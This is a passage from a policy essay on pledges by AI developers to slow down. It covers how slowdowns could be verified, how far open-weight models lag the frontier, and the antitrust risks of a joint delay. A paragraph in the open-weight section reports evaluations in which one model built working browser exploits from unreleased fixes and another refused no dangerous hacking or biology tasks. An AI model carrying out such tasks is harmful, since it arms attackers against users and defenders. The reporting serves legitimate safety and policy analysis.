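The number of releases is also a poor measure of speed. A developer can divide one advance among several models of different sizes and prices. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index but matched Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Four such releases in seven weeks could add less capability than one large release after a year.

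Amodei's version of pacing doesn't require fewer releases either, so a company could release a model every month and still claim to be pacing itself. He wrote that pacing means giving developers adequate time to make their models safe, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

A long gap between releases would be hard to interpret too, because outsiders rarely know when a company originally meant to act. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, is measured against a plan to start training in November, and rivals could not have checked that plan at the time.

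### What would show that a developer had slowed down

Better evidence would have to come from a company's internal records, which an outside evaluator could check.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Planned training and release dates, given to an evaluator in advance | Whether the company really started or released later than it had intended |
| Start date, end date and computing power of each large training run | Whether it made up for a late start by using more chips |
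| Shares of staff and computing power used to improve capabilities | Whether it moved resources to safety work |
| Date when each new model first helped to build its successor | Whether it kept to a waiting period |
| Scores of unreleased models on the same tests over time | Whether its capabilities grew more slowly |

No single record would be enough. Suppose a developer plans a 12-week training run but starts six weeks late, then uses twice as many chips and finishes in six weeks. The model would be ready on the original date. The company would have started late, and might have used the delay well, but its rivals would have gained no time to catch up. An evaluator that checked only the start date would miss this.

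The records would also need to start before the pledge. If the test scores of a developer's models had been rising by ten points a year before the pledge and rose by six a year after it, that would suggest a slowdown, though the cause might be a shortage of chips or harder research. Evaluators could narrow down the cause by comparing developers. If those that had pledged to slow down did so while the others continued at their old speed, the pledge would be a more likely explanation.

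A slowdown by one company wouldn't show that its rivals were holding it to a promise. To tell, evaluators would need to see whether developers changed their plans when they learned that a rival had waited or had stopped waiting. Leahy did something like this when he withheld his copy of GPT-2, but none of the later delays by major developers is a clear example.

Anthropic's next training run could be a first test. METR, which already has access to some of the company's internal data, could confirm when the run began, how much computing power it used and what the transferred staff had worked on in the meantime. Publishing those facts soon afterwards would give OpenAI and Google stronger evidence to respond to than an essay.

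## Developers outside the agreement, and competition law

If OpenAI and Google matched Anthropic's delay, developers outside the agreement could keep developing and releasing models. Once an outsider catches up, the members lose customers by waiting, and their delay no longer keeps a dangerous ability off the market. A group of developers can therefore delay releases only for about as long as its lead lasts.

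### How big the lead is

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest outsiders to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, no open-weight model had beaten it, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

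Hacking ability gives a longer lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October comparison by the research group Epoch AI, in which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai. It scored between two OpenAI models released in March and April, which put it six to seven months behind. Some of the scores came from only a few tests, and the comparison predates Kimi's open weights. The UK institute found a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

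| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3 | Amazon Ergo (US) | General ability | 177 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 23 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | Hacking | 4–7 months |

These figures could overstate the lead. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi on October 23. By our calculation from Raschka's dates, that was only 52 days after a closed model reached the same score. On another index that Willison quotes, Kimi ranked ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

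The lead could also be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, which are harder to train for. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. Moonshot may have unreleased models too, so nobody outside these companies knows the true lead.

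### How much delay a lead allows

If members slow to a fraction *s* of their old speed while outsiders keep advancing at that old speed, the members' lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

| Members' new speed | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80% of full speed | 15 months | 30 months |

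Members that work at half speed for six months make three months' worth of progress, so they fall three months behind their old schedule, the same delay as a three-month stop would cause. A 93-day lead is long enough for six of Anthropic's 14-day waits between models, but for only one wait of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

Members would probably end the delay earlier to keep some of their lead. But outsiders that learn from the leaders' models and research would slow down too, so the lead would last longer. A group that delays only its releases and keeps developing in private doesn't lose its technical lead, but it gives customers time to go elsewhere.

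For misuse, the lead is the time defenders have to prepare. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

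### Who has not signed

Microsoft and Amazon are the largest American developers missing from the White House Accord, which has six signatories. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and France's Mistral haven't signed it either.

Amazon's absence from the Accord matters little for now, because the Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. If the signatories added a speed limit, Amazon, which is six months behind, could use the time to catch up. But persuading Amazon to join wouldn't let the others wait any longer, because Moonshot, another outsider, is closer behind. The length of a safe delay depends on the nearest outsider, so a pledge among American companies can cover almost the whole American industry and still allow a delay of only about three months.

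### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argue that if American developers slow down, adversaries who don't share their worries will catch up. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Good arguments support this view. American companies can't see what Chinese developers do internally, so they couldn't tell whether those developers were keeping a promise to slow down. If AI speeds up AI research, a lost lead may be impossible to win back. If a developer with weaker safeguards overtakes the American companies, the world gets the same dangerous abilities at about the same time, with less protection.

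Amodei's reply is that American developers should slow down by no more than their lead. They would use some of that lead for safety work without falling behind. They also have far more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. However, Moonshot came within about two months of the best public models despite China's smaller share, so the advantage in chips may not protect the lead for long.

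Another reply is that China has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results on pacing might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, each might prefer to slow down as long as the other did. Amodei has suggested several agreements, which ABC News lists from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release, perhaps by a global body; and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

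These replies make a good case for a short delay, but not for a long one that China hasn't joined. Even a short delay requires a reliable estimate of the lead. If members think they are six months ahead when they are really three, they could fall three months behind before they notice.

### Why a joint delay resembles a cartel

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

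Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies three kinds of cooperation that could create competition law problems for AI developers: restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing information. A joint delay could count as restricting output, because customers would wait longer for better models.

Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Agreements about technology alone can also break competition law. In 2021 European regulators fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law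 required. That deal made cars dirtier, whereas an AI delay would be meant to make models safer, but both involve rivals agreeing to hold back a better product.

The table gives our own ranking of the legal risks.

| What developers do together | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write common safety tests and standards | Lower | Each company still decides when to release |
| Share security flaws and cases of misuse | Lower | This reveals little about commercial plans |
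| Exchange unreleased test scores, training schedules or release dates | High | Rivals can use them to coordinate |
| Agree on a delay or a speed limit | Highest | It directly restricts competition |

American regulators are getting similar advice. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The investment firm a16z (2026) wants them to protect joint work on AI evaluation and misuse, but to remain highly suspicious of companies that share their plans for prices, output or innovation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes a warning that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos with companies working on cyber defence, "risks violating Section 1".

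The information that would best show whether rivals are keeping a pledge is also what a cartel would need. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recommends restoring a 1996 safe harbour for health-care providers and extending it to other data that is combined, anonymous or old enough. The 1996 rule covered surveys of prices and costs that used data more than three months old from at least five providers. Similar data would be nearly useless for checking a pledge on speed, because three months is about as long as the whole lead over Moonshot and an anonymous average can't show which developer sped up.

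An outside evaluator would reduce the risk from sharing information if it told rivals only whether each developer was within an agreed limit, but the agreement on the limit could still be illegal.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after four AI leaders endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers want to represent paying users across the United States. They say the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several developers, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

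The plaintiffs object to private agreements between competitors, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The case appears to be unresolved as of early December.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, it hasn't been enough to allege that competitors acted alike. The September statements contained no firm commitment, which made them weak pledges but should help the companies in court. Clearer commitments between developers would make such a lawsuit stronger.

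The law leaves some room for a self-enforcing arrangement, because a developer can usually watch what its rivals do and decide for itself to match them. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI then delays its own without any understanding between them, that is probably legal. A public offer to hold back if a rival does the same is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, over remarks its chief executive had made to investors, and the company settled. He had said Valassis would stop fighting for its main rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone, and would otherwise go back to cutting prices. An AI company's offer to hold back if its rivals do has the same structure, though its purpose is different.

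### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei said in September that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both may be right, because a company can host evaluators or do more safety research on its own, but it can't agree on a common limit on the pace of development without talking to its rivals.

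The request has since grown, or at least others describe it more broadly. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

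Many specialists would prefer something in between. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published "AI & Antitrust", a set of answers from its panel of antitrust experts. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The panel includes senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to an earlier Chamber page (2025). An article in Lawfare suggests guidance stating that courts and regulators should judge genuine safety research under the rule of reason. It also suggests that Congress could create safe harbours modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

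Guidance would make joint testing and information sharing less risky, but it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. Companies that wanted reliable protection for an agreed delay would probably need a law. In that case, developers would need the government's permission to make the pledge, though they might be able to keep it without government enforcement.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower form of cooperation in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They study the danger, put safeguards in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

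Alaga and Schuett describe four versions and name antitrust law as a major obstacle. The last column is our own assessment.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, if they really decide separately |
| Developers agree in advance to pause together | Their agreement | High |
| One auditor tests all their models, and they agree to pause if any model fails | Their agreement and the auditor's findings | High, though they need to share less with each other |
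| The law requires tests and pauses | Government enforcement | Low |

The two low-risk versions rely on public pressure or the law rather than on promises between rivals. The version with a single auditor would probably work best as a pledge, because a developer has reason to hide a failed test and an auditor makes that harder. It would still be an agreement between competitors to stop work, but it would be easier to defend in court than a general slowdown because each pause responds to a particular danger and ends when the safeguards are ready.

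### Are fewer developers safer?

Qi argues that competition policy can make AI more dangerous because the race starts earlier when there are more firms. Qi concludes that a market with only two firms is safer, and calls this the "concentration paradox".

The result depends on Qi's assumption that the first firm to release gets 70% of the market however many rivals it has. If the first firm instead always got 2⅓ times as much as each rival, as it does when there are two firms, the shares with three firms would be 54%, 23% and 23%. We calculate that the race would then begin at 0.38 for any number of firms, so the paradox would disappear.

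Fewer firms would still find it easier to keep a pledge, because the 1 − 1/*n* threshold holds under either assumption.

Qi's evidence from real releases is also weak. Qi notes that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and attributes the shorter gap to growing competition. But OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so the company must have had a version of GPT-4 before GPT-3.5 came out.

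Even if concentration did delay releases, it could make safety worse in other ways. A company with no competitors can't lose customers or staff to a more careful rival, so it has less to gain from a good reputation. Qi's model also leaves out higher prices and the danger of giving a few companies control of a powerful technology.

Critics have a serious argument that safety agreements protect incumbents. The companies writing the rules are already ahead, and they can afford audits that would strain a start-up. Slowing down together can also be profitable, as it is for both firms in Qi's example. Safety rules have helped incumbents shut out competitors before. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. They cited fire safety, but a jury found that they had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court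 upheld the verdict in 1988.

On the other side, competition for customers does little to protect people who never bought the product. A voluntary slowdown also gives developers outside the agreement time to catch up, which makes it a poor way to exclude them. The objection that a slowdown protects the leading developers is hard to reconcile with the objection that it lets China overtake them.

The charge is more convincing when the leaders' rules also bind other developers, for example through a law the leaders helped write. A start-up would be less exposed if the rules applied only to models above a certain level of capability, set by people with no stake in the leading companies.
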